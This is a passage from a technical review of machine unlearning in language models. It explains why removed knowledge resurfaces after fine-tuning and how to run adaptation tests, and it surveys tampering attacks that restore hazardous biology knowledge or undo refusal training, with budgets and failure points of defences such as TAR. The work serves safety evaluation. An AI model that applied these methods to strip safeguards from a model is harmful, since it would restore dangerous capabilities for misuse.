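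Connectivity is harder to interpret in language models. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, joined pairs of edited models by curved paths and tested 16 points along each path. On one path between two RMU models, scores on the forget and retain sets barely changed, but a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100. Models that lie close together and score similarly can differ in how much they leak about their training data.

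### Why training on a new task can lead back to the old one

*Unicycling Helps Your French* (Harvey and Stone, 1995) gives a geometrical reason to expect unrelated training to restore a lost capability. The title comes from a joke about a student who has forgotten some French and prepares for the exam by learning to ride a unicycle.

They treat a network's $n$ weights as the coordinates of a point. Let $A$ be the weights of the original network, which performs some task perfectly. Forgetting moves the weights a distance $r$ in a random direction, to a point $B$ on a sphere around $A$. Training on a new task then moves them in a straight line from $B$ towards a point $C$, which is a distance $d$ from $A$. If the line passes through the sphere, the weights first move closer to $A$, and performance on the original task improves for a while.

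When $C$ is itself inside the sphere, this always happens. When $C$ is outside, it fails only if $B$ happens to lie on the cap of the sphere that faces $C$. The edge of this cap is at an angle $\theta$ from the line between $A$ and $C$, where $\cos\theta = r/d$. The chance of no initial recovery is the cap's share of the sphere's surface:

$$R = \frac{\int_0^{\theta} \sin^{n-2}\varphi \, d\varphi}{\int_0^{\pi} \sin^{n-2}\varphi \, d\varphi}$$

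At 45 degrees, $C$ is about 1.41 times as far from $A$ as $B$ is, and the formula gives:

| Number of weights | Upper integral | Lower integral | Chance of no initial recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 3.142 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.293 | 2 | 14.6% |
| 10 | 0.0064 | 0.859 | 0.75% |

The chance shrinks because, in a space with many dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere lies almost at right angles to any chosen direction, so a random $B$ almost never lands on the cap. For a network with thousands of weights, some initial recovery is practically certain unless $C$ is extremely far away.

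The ratio doesn't give the size of the recovery, but the same geometry does. With many weights, the lines from $A$ to $B$ and from $A$ to $C$ are almost at right angles, so after a fraction $t$ of the journey from $B$ to $C$ the distance from $A$ is about

$$\sqrt{(1-t)^2 r^2 + t^2 d^2}.$$

If $d = 1.41r$, the weights are closest to $A$ a third of the way along, at a distance of $0.82r$. They are back at distance $r$ two-thirds of the way along and finish $1.41r$ from $A$. A test run only at the end would show worse performance on the old task than before the new training, and would miss the improvement along the way. If $d = 10r$, the closest approach is $0.995r$, and the recovery would be too small to notice.

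This may explain why the retain set worked so well for Siddiqui and colleagues. The original weights already classified the retained pictures correctly, so training on those pictures could move the weights toward a point very near $A$. The model recovered somewhat less when the researchers fine-tuned it on pictures it had never trained on.

### The 380 runs

Harvey and Stone tested their prediction on a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. They trained it on 100 pairs of binary patterns, then made it forget them by training it on five new pairs for 400 epochs. They then trained it on another five pairs for 50 epochs, testing it on the original 100 after each epoch. They repeated this for every ordered choice of two sets from a pool of 20 five-pair sets, which gave 380 runs. In a second version, they replaced the first round of new training with random noise that moved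 the weights about as far as that training had.

| Cause of forgetting | Runs that had improved on the old task after one epoch | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| New training | 241 of 380 (63.4%) | Fewer than half still better after the fifth epoch |
| Random noise | 248 of 380 (65.3%) | More than half still better after all 50 epochs |

The effect exists, but it is far from the near-certainty that the geometry predicts for about 2,000 weights. Harvey and Stone attribute the gap to their simplifying assumptions. Real training does not follow a straight line, and forgetting caused by new training does not move the weights in a random direction. Many different weight settings may also solve the new task, in which case training can move toward the nearest one. The 380 runs all started from one trained network and reused the same 20 sets, so they are not independent. Harvey and Stone also counted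 only how many runs improved, not how much each improved.

The timing matters most for a removal test. Unlearning is a kind of further training, so it resembles the version in which the improvement soon faded. An evaluator who tested only after the 50th epoch would have missed the recovery in many of those runs.

### Relearning part of the material

Harvey and Stone extended an older discovery. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski noticed in 1986 that when a network had partly lost a set of associations, retraining it on some of them also improved the others. Hinton and David Plaut analysed the effect in 1987. The effect sometimes occurs in people too. In one experiment, volunteers learned a scrambled keyboard and forgot much of it, and relearning some of the letters helped them with the rest. Other studies have found no such benefit.

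James Stone and Peter Jupp called this free-lunch learning. In *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007), they proved that it becomes more likely as the number of weights grows. Their network is linear, with a single output $y = w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ holds the weights. Suppose it has learned two sets of associations perfectly, with weights $w_0$, and forgetting then adds a random error $v$. Relearning the second set removes the part of $v$ that affects the answers to that set and leaves the rest alone:

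$$w_2 - w_0 = v - Pv$$

Here $w_2$ is the vector of weights after relearning, and $P$ projects onto the span of the relearned inputs. The remaining error is shorter than $v$, so performance on the first set usually improves too. *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks* (Jupp and Stone, 2008) shows that the chance of it getting worse is at most $4/n_2$, where $n_2$ is the number of relearned associations, so with 400 associations the chance is at most 1%.

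Here too, recovery can be likely but small. For random inputs, the formulas imply that relearning removes about $n_2/n$ of the squared error on the other set. A network with 100 weights that relearns 50 associations gets back about half of what it lost on the rest. Ten texts of a thousand tokens contain only about 10,000 predictions, while a model such as Zephyr-7B has 7 billion weights. If language models behaved like this linear network, fine-tuning on ten texts would restore almost nothing.

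The effect also depends on how the network forgot. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) replaces random error with decay, which multiplies every weight by the same factor. Relearning one set then makes performance on the other worse on average, because the changes that repair the first set act as noise on the second. Decay, unlike random error, leaves no noise for relearning to remove.

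In their simulations, a network with 100 weights learned two sets of 50 associations. By their formula, relearning one set after decay raises the squared error on each association in the other set by about $(1-r)^2$ on average. If every weight shrinks to half its size ($r = 0.5$), the error is 0.25 before relearning and about 0.5 afterwards. With 1,000 associations in each set and random inputs and answers, Jupp and Stone's bounds show that relearning one set has at most a 0.4% chance of harming the other if the weights were changed by random error, and at most a 1.2% chance of helping it if they decayed.

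Nobody has proved for deep networks that edits which shrink weights are safer than edits which scatter them, and the results from the image classifiers are mixed. Weight decay resisted recovery, as the theorem would suggest, but adding random noise resisted it at least as well. Many different sets of weights can classify the retained pictures correctly, so after a large random displacement, training may settle on a nearby set instead of returning to the original. The theorem also concerns relearning part of the forgotten material, whereas the classifiers were retrained without any of it. An evaluator shouldn't skip any test because an edit works by pruning or decay.

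### Chance or directed reversal

Unlearning doesn't move a language model's weights in a random direction, so the main assumption of the random accounts fails. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning and found that they were very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. The random accounts also predict much smaller recoveries than researchers have measured. A better explanation is that ordinary training pushes the weights back along the path they took during unlearning.

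This can happen when the forgotten material and the new data depend on the same weights. If $L_f$ is the loss on the forgotten material and $L_u$ the loss on the new data, one small training step of size $\eta$ on the new data changes $L_f$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_f \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_f \cdot \nabla L_u.$$

The gradients $\nabla L_f$ and $\nabla L_u$ describe how each loss changes as each weight changes. If their dot product is positive, training on the new data also lowers the loss on the forgotten material, and if it is near zero, that loss barely changes.

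Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked for directed reversal in two-layer networks. Each network learned to report whether any of several clauses was true, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". Networks this simple store the clauses in their weights in a form researchers can read directly. The researchers erased one clause, fine-tuned the network on the others for up to 60 epochs, and counted the erased clause as recovered if the network detected it at least 80% of the time.

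The clause returned in 46% of the networks after gradient ascent, and in 83% after a method that subtracts the weight changes associated with learning it. It returned in none after distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one using only permitted data. The distilled networks stored their clauses in quite different weights, so later training had no old arrangement of weights to restore.

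For the subtraction method, Kodama and colleagues compared the weight changes during fine-tuning with those made by the erasure. On average, 96% to 100% of the length of the fine-tuning change lay along the line of the erasure change. For a clause of four variables, a random change would average about 42%. The measure would be the same whether the weights moved back along that line or further out, but they presumably moved back, since the clause returned. This is good evidence against random drift in very small networks, but only suggestive for large ones.

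Experiments on language models fit the same explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* that training Zephyr-7B on school mathematics or news classification weakened unlearning done with either NPO or RMU. They added a penalty during unlearning that, roughly speaking, leaves the edited model with little to gain from small adjustments towards one unrelated task. Averaged over six fine-tuning tasks, this made the edit 23% more robust than RMU. The penalty used a single dataset but also helped against training on others, so different kinds of ordinary training probably push the weights in partly similar directions.

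An edit can also avoid the directions that ordinary text uses. *RepSelect* (2026) restricts weight changes to directions specific to the forget set. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average probability of the right answer on WMDP's biology questions from 16.0% to 2.0%. That probability rose no higher than 2.0% during ten epochs of training on WikiText, and no higher than 2.1% on biology web pages. Unrelated training therefore does not always restore a removed capability in a large model, whatever the geometry of random points predicts. The overlap between gradients may also explain why Yoon and colleagues could restore names by training on similarly worded questions about other people, though they did not measure that overlap.

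### A collapse that reverses itself

Fine-tuning can also hide knowledge and then reveal it again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on invented biographies of two groups of people, with details such as home towns and employers drawn from a separate list for each group. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group's facts, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data, collapsed early, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

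Palit and colleagues explain the collapse by a shift that all facts share. The model answers every question about home towns in a similar way, so early training on the new people also moves its activations for the old ones. In a simplified model, the activation $h_a$ for an old fact changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of what all the facts' inputs have in common and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The shift favours the second list, so answers from the first list lose out.

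The recovery comes from normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, it shrinks the part of the activation that identifies each individual fact. At first this doesn't affect the new facts, because the model hasn't learned them yet. Once it has, the shift interferes with them too, so training reverses it and the old facts become readable again. But smaller changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the slow decline at the end.

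When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the small model's outputs, the collapse disappeared. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on new facts and tracked its recall of real facts it already knew. Recall collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned details, but it never recovered when they were about real products and their makers. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. This is strong evidence for one organised shift in this model, though the team tested no other pretrained model and did not study deliberate unlearning.

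Harvey and Stone's networks tended to improve at once and then decline, while Palit and colleagues' models declined first and improved later. Changing the learning rate and batch size shifted the training step of the low point by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at the low point was nearly the same. Evaluators should therefore record both the number of updates and how well the model has learned the fine-tuning task at each checkpoint, and continue until it has learned that task. If the original model's score on the target questions also drops at a checkpoint during the same fine-tuning, a low score from the edited model at that checkpoint is poor evidence of removal.

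## Testing after adaptation aimed at the capability

People who download a model's weights can train it on anything they like, including the material its developer tried to remove. To test whether the removal withstands this, an evaluator trains the edited model to regain the capability and records how much training that takes. Few developers seemed to do this in mid-2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested what those models could do with their safeguards removed.

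### Why the result is a cost

With enough good texts and computing, anyone can teach biology to a capable language model, whether or not it ever knew the subject. An evaluator who trains for long enough will always see the capability appear, so readers learn almost nothing from a report that it "can be restored". The useful result is how many examples and training steps, and how much computing and skilled work, the model needed to reach the capability.

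To measure a price, the evaluator first has to define success. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, set two conditions. After the training, the model must score above one threshold on the forbidden subject and above another on ordinary tasks. The second condition excludes attacks that wreck the model while forcing the forbidden answers into it. The cost of restoring the capability is then

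$$C = \min\{\,b : \text{some training run with budget } b \text{ meets both conditions}\,\}.$$

If a run succeeds with 100 examples, $C$ is at most 100 examples. If it fails, $C$ could still be lower, since another learning rate or dataset might have worked. Adaptation tests therefore give only upper limits on $C$, and the strength of a claim of resistance depends on how thoroughly the testers searched for a setup that works.

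A low score just after the edit is a poor guide to how much training it would take to restore the capability. As in benign fine-tuning, the effect of one small training step depends on how much the gradients for the forbidden subject and the training data overlap, not on the starting score. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on a small model that had never seen 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They applied unlearning methods using some facts about the authors, then trained the model on other facts about them. They measured how readily it reproduced the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO. The gains were almost equal (0.225 and 0.214), although the NPO model had started more than three times as high.

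### Eight methods and sixteen steps

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of unlearning methods under attack. The researchers applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge, then tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's weights or activations. No fine-tuning run used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the methods, the table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and a score out of ten for the quality of the edited model's written answers. The original model scored 70% on the questions and 7.8 for its writing.

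| Method | After the edit | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting trains the model so that its activations for hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. TAR (tamper attack resistance) is designed to survive fine-tuning. The two methods not in the table each recovered about 85%.

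Prompt attacks alone would have made representation rerouting look very secure, since the best one raised accuracy by only two points. Fine-tuning was much more effective. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. That is too little training to teach a model so much biology from scratch, as were the ten examples that Łucki and colleagues used.

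The recovered shares come from the best attack of each kind, and some of the fine-tuning data was general biology or Wikipedia text. The shares therefore show how easily the capability returned, but not how much of the return depended on hazardous text. The original model also gained a point from the best tampering attack, which explains how ELM's share could exceed 100%.

TAR resisted nearly everything, but its writing score had fallen to 1.2. Che and colleagues combine forgetting and damage in one number,

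$$U = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (G_0 - G)}{W_0 - 0.25},$$

where $W$ is accuracy on the biology questions, $G$ is an average of general tests in which the writing score counts for half, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. A perfect edit scores 1. For representation rerouting the sum is $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96$, and for TAR it is $(0.42 - 0.38)/0.45 = 0.09$. An attacker would have gained little from either version of the TAR model, but neither would anyone else.

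Adaptation tests can also be informative about models whose weights stay private. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 edited models. It also matched or beat prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team on 60 of the 65. A developer who can't foresee every jailbreak can use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what jailbreaks might extract. But all the models came from the same original, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

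### Training a model to resist adaptation

TAR belongs to a group of methods that rehearse the attack in advance. In the notation of Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, the developer minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'),$$

where $\theta'$ is what the weights would become after a short simulated attack. $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, and $R$ is large if the simulated attack has made progress. The weak point is the word "short". The developer has to choose how long an attack to simulate before the release, and the attacker decides how long to train afterwards.

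*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to stay robust under the paper's rigorous tests, which ran for up to 500 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues then re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi and Wei's team repeated the attacks with a different random seed, training program, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or dataset, and such changes overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. None of these changes requires special skill, and an attacker using different software would make several of them by accident.

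Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences to four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each defended model on 9,000 examples of complying with harmful requests. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. A separate model graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they were. The score was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372.

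The 72 rises varied widely, from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model, so the defences had made almost no difference. A defence called VAA kept Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout, but it also lowered the model's general ability, which was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr.

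These experiments measure whether a model refuses, and a model that stops refusing can reveal knowledge that nobody tried to remove, so they are only indirect evidence about unlearning. They are good evidence that short tests make defences look stronger than they are. The same applies to *TamperBench* (2026), which runs a common set of tampering tests on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with an extension to models of 32 and 70 billion. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that resistance to fine-tuning did not carry over to other kinds of attack.

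### Models that never learned the material

The models that best resist adaptation are those that never learned the capability because the relevant material was filtered out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained such filtered models on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They attacked each model four times, twice by changing all the weights and twice with LoRA. They report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models edited after training.

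The attack had to close only a small gap. On the 868 questions that models can't answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and one of the filtered models scored 33.9%. The unfiltered model was also weak for its size, because the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full set of biology questions, on which Llama 3.1 8B scores 72%. It is not known whether filtering would protect a more capable model equally well.

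O'Brien and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the filtered model did worse because its training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained both models on 98,764 such questions, screened to remove hazardous biology, and both gained about two points, so the gap barely changed.

A model's score on hazardous questions may rise after further training even if the model hasn't learned the hazardous facts. In another experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite the forget set with false information and mixed the results into the last phase of training, hoping to make the filtered models harder to teach. Scores on the hazardous questions often rose instead. False documents shouldn't teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. An attack that trains a model on real texts could raise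 scores in the same way.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training data. In one version, called loss masking, the model could read those tokens but was never trained to predict them. In another, called removal, a placeholder replaced them. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered data, and also applied RMU to unfiltered models.

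They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. For every model they picked the learning rate that got there in the fewest steps, a fairer comparison than using one rate for all. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models needed more tokens than the RMU model by these factors:

| Filtering method | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
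|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Loss masking | 3 times |
| Removal of tokens | 13 times |

Before the attack, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, so an immediate test would have ranked it first for removing the capability. Its loss fell steeply almost as soon as the attack's training began, and it ranked last in the test after adaptation.

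The figure for whole documents is hard to reconcile with the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report for much the same kind of filtering. Part of the difference may be that the two experiments stop at different points. Matching the unfiltered model on all medical text is a demanding target, and even a model with plenty of hidden knowledge may need a lot of training to close the last of the gap. An attacker would probably settle for less. Model size may also contribute, since Rathi and Radford found that RMU's disadvantage grew with size, and their models were smaller than those O'Brien and colleagues used. Until someone runs both measurements on the same models, the tenfold advantage is best read as applying only to the test that produced it.

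Distillation can provide some of this benefit when a model already knows the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, report that a few steps of fine-tuning reversed unlearning even when they had trained the model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. Matching that model's outputs had not removed the knowledge from the weights. But when they trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate an unlearned model, it learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones.

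To avoid training from scratch, Lee and colleagues also distilled the unlearned model into a partly noised copy of itself. This made unlearning on WMDP more robust too. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiments stopped at models of 500 million parameters and 500 attack steps, so the method is promising but has not been tested against a long attack on a large model.

### How a weak test misleads

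A test can stop too early. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) compared their method, LOCUS, with three others. LOCUS changes only the parts of a network that seem to cause the target capability, and avoids directions that matter to other abilities. In one experiment, they started every method from about 40% on WMDP, which is good practice because a method can look more durable at every later point just because it started lower. All the models recovered, but the LOCUS models generally did so more slowly.

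They give exact scores for a separate experiment, in which they trained the models on 100 questions from the biology part of WMDP. Here the starting scores were close but not equal. For Qwen3-8B, which originally scored 64.8%, the averages over three random seeds were as follows, with the recovered share in brackets:

| Method | After the edit | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
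| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% (52%) | 61.0% (85%) | 63.8% (96%) | 64.5% (99%) |
| Activation-based edit | 42.3% | 48.2% (26%) | 55.6% (59%) | 60.5% (81%) | 63.8% (96%) |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% (9%) | 44.5% (25%) | 51.2% (50%) | 58.4% (76%) |

An evaluator who stopped after ten steps would have reported that LOCUS worked. After 100 steps, it had lost three-quarters of its effect, and the score was still rising. The LOCUS model took about 50 steps to reach the score that the gradient ascent model reached in ten. That fivefold increase is a real improvement, but it hardly hinders an attacker, who only has to leave the program running a little longer. Das and Roy claim only that LOCUS slows recovery. Their edited models also started well above the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the capability had never been hidden.

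Using a single learning rate can have a similar effect. If the rate is too low, the weights barely move, and if it is too high, general ability collapses and the run fails the second condition for success. The best rate also differs between methods, so a fixed rate may make the edit it suits least look better than it is. Das and Roy used one rate for every method. O'Brien and colleagues list one rate for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, so half of their attacks may have been weaker than they could have been.

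Random seeds matter when an attack works only some of the time. If it succeeds with one seed in five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, and five runs will all miss it about 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). An evaluator needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per setting. This matters little for the many runs in which a defence clearly failed, but VAA on Zephyr appeared to hold, and another seed might have broken it. Averaging across attacks can also hide a success. O'Brien and colleagues plot the mean and spread of four attacks, but an attacker could run all four and keep the best result.

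Adapting the model on one dataset is also not enough, because the texts may be poorly matched to the test or lack the sentence forms that restore an answer. Che and colleagues used both the hazardous and the general biology collections, which is more informative than using either alone. Zloczower and colleagues lengthened their attack by repeating the same 9,000 examples, so their results are weak evidence about an attacker with more varied material.

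### Choosing and reporting a budget

Published training budgets vary greatly. O'Brien and colleagues collected the largest numbers of examples and steps used in earlier attempts to restore hazardous biology knowledge. The last column below multiplies the largest number of steps by the largest batch size, which gives an upper limit because the two may come from different runs.

| Study | Different examples | Steps | Examples processed, at most |
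|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* | 54,258 | 500 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The largest adaptation budget is 5,000 times the smallest. A small budget was enough to support the argument in studies where the capability returned quickly, but it is a problem when someone cites a small test as evidence that a model resists adaptation.

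The budget should match a plausible attacker's resources. Computing power is rarely the limit. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. They argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

They expect good data to be the harder thing to get, and mention that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure overstates the attacker's cost, since it includes expert-written test questions that an attacker doesn't need. It could also understate the difficulty of getting the data, because dangerous material is harder to find than the milder texts in WMDP. Nobody has measured how data quality affects the result, so evaluators should vary the amount of data separately from the number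 of training steps.

An evaluator can use the test's own results to decide when to stop. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice by Nicholas Carlini and others, from research on attacks against image classifiers, to plot success against the number of steps and check that doubling the steps no longer helps. If the score is still rising at the end, as it was for LOCUS, the evaluator ran out of budget before reaching the model's limit.

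A curve from one long training run can understate how well a shorter attack would work. Training programs usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start and lower it towards the end, on a schedule fitted to the whole run. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the learning rate was still rising for the first 337 steps. An attacker who planned to stop at step 300 would have used a faster schedule and might have done much better by that point. To measure a short attack, the evaluator has to run it separately, with a schedule fitted to its length.

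Testers should give the original model the same training to get an idea of how high the score could go. They should also measure general ability at every checkpoint. In one run with VAA on Qwen3-8B, the harmfulness score peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Reporting only the last checkpoint would understate the harmfulness an attacker could have reached earlier in the run, and reporting only the peak would leave out the damage to the model.

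A usable report gives the cost of reaching a stated level. For example, "the model regained half of its loss after 50 steps on 100 examples" is a result that others can check and compare. If the model never got that far, the matching statement is that it had not regained half of its loss within 10,000 steps, together with everything the evaluator tried. That means:

- the number of different examples, the tokens processed and the number of steps
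- the datasets and the forms of question in them
- every learning rate, the number of seeds, and whether all the weights changed or only added ones
- processor-hours, and the days that people spent tuning the attack
- the best run as well as the typical one, with general ability for both

People tend to leave out the effort spent tuning the attack, which affects the result as much as the other factors do. A specialist who spends a week making adjustments can turn a failed attack into a successful one without adding any steps to the final run.

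### Worst-case fine-tuning by developers

A developer can also estimate how dangerous its model would be if an attacker made it as capable as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public.

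This standard differs from measuring the share of the removed capability that returns. A model could regain everything an edit had removed and still pass, provided it added little to what people could already do with other systems. It could also fail without recovering anything, if the attacker's training taught it something new. For a decision about release, the model's absolute level of capability matters more than whether that capability was removed and then recovered.

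A developer is well placed to run such a test because it has more computing power and knows the model better than most attackers, but it also has an interest in the outcome. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI described extensive fine-tuning but didn't report the number of examples, the number of steps or the batch size. Outsiders therefore can't tell how thorough the fine-tuning was, or whether a longer run would have closed the gap with o3. The comparison also becomes outdated quickly as attack methods improve, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

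### Harmless stand-ins

An adaptation test on a dangerous subject requires the evaluator to collect hazardous texts. If the attack works, the model learns from them and gains the capability that the test is meant to guard against. Publishing the details would help others do the same. Most researchers therefore practise on a harmless capability that they treat as if it were forbidden.

WMDP is a partial stand-in, since its questions leave out the most dangerous knowledge. Medicine, geography, programming languages and invented people are even safer subjects. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Even then, models trained on ordinary web text did poorly on medical questions, so the researchers had to switch to a more educational collection of text. If the original model can hardly do the task, there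 is little capability to remove or measure.

The stand-in should also be the same kind of thing as the real target. A skill such as writing Perl, which came back after eight examples in Proud and Fram's models, may behave quite differently from a set of rare facts. Willingness to do something is a third kind of target. When O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose makers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data, it resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered one. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from few documents, and that a model can pick up a harmful tone or habit from almost anything. A developer who used rude language as the stand-in when testing a biology filter could therefore wrongly conclude that filtering is useless.

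Stand-in subjects are better for ranking removal methods than for estimating how much data an attacker would need on the real subject. An attacker needed 13 times as much data against token removal as against RMU, which is useful to know when choosing between them. But the number of medical tokens involved is a poor guide to a subject on which good texts are scarce, secret or scattered. An evaluator can openly use the stand-in to choose learning rates, debug the attack and find out how many seeds it needs. The run on the real subject can then be short and restricted to a few authorised people, who publish the scores and the budget, keep the data private and delete the retrained weights.

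## Telling recovery from new learning

When a score rises in an adaptation test, the training may have uncovered knowledge that the edit left in the weights, or it may have taught the model that knowledge again. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, but it should matter to a developer because the two cases call for different remedies. A better edit might still remove knowledge that was only hidden. But if any capable model would have learned the subject just as quickly, a better edit will not help much, and the developer may have to keep the weights private.

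### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger separate the two explanations by never training on the facts they test. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that give no help in guessing one another.
2. Split them at random into a training part, T, and a validation part, V.
3. Unlearn both parts.
4. Retrain the edited model on T.
5. Test it on V.

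The year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain can't be inferred from the fact that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If retraining a model on some dates also brings back unrelated dates that weren't in the retraining data, the model must still have had those dates in its weights. The test can work because an edit often suppresses all the facts on a subject in the same way, so undoing the suppression for the retrained facts (T) also undoes it for the held-out facts (V).

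Behind the procedure is a strict definition of removal. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ the answer to a question. The edit has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Deeb and Roger's example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If both years seem equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit. Someone who could read the edited weights perfectly should still be right only half the time. If they were right three times in four, the mutual information would be about 0.19 bits, and the edit would fail. Put another way, if the true year had been 1949 and the training texts had given that year, the edited weights should come out no different, apart from the usual randomness of training.

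Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so accuracy on V stands in for it. High accuracy means the model still had the information, since T could not have supplied it. Accuracy near the guessing rate is weaker evidence that the information was gone, because a better attack might have found more. The definition covers only answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

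*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a different criterion. It counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed. By that criterion, RMU and NPO erase knowledge, even though light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. The word "erased" would therefore mislead people about a model with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune.

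### Results for knowledge from pretraining

Deeb and Roger built four datasets, each with five parts of 157 facts. They used four parts as T and one as V.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, in categories with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill | Pretraining |
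| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

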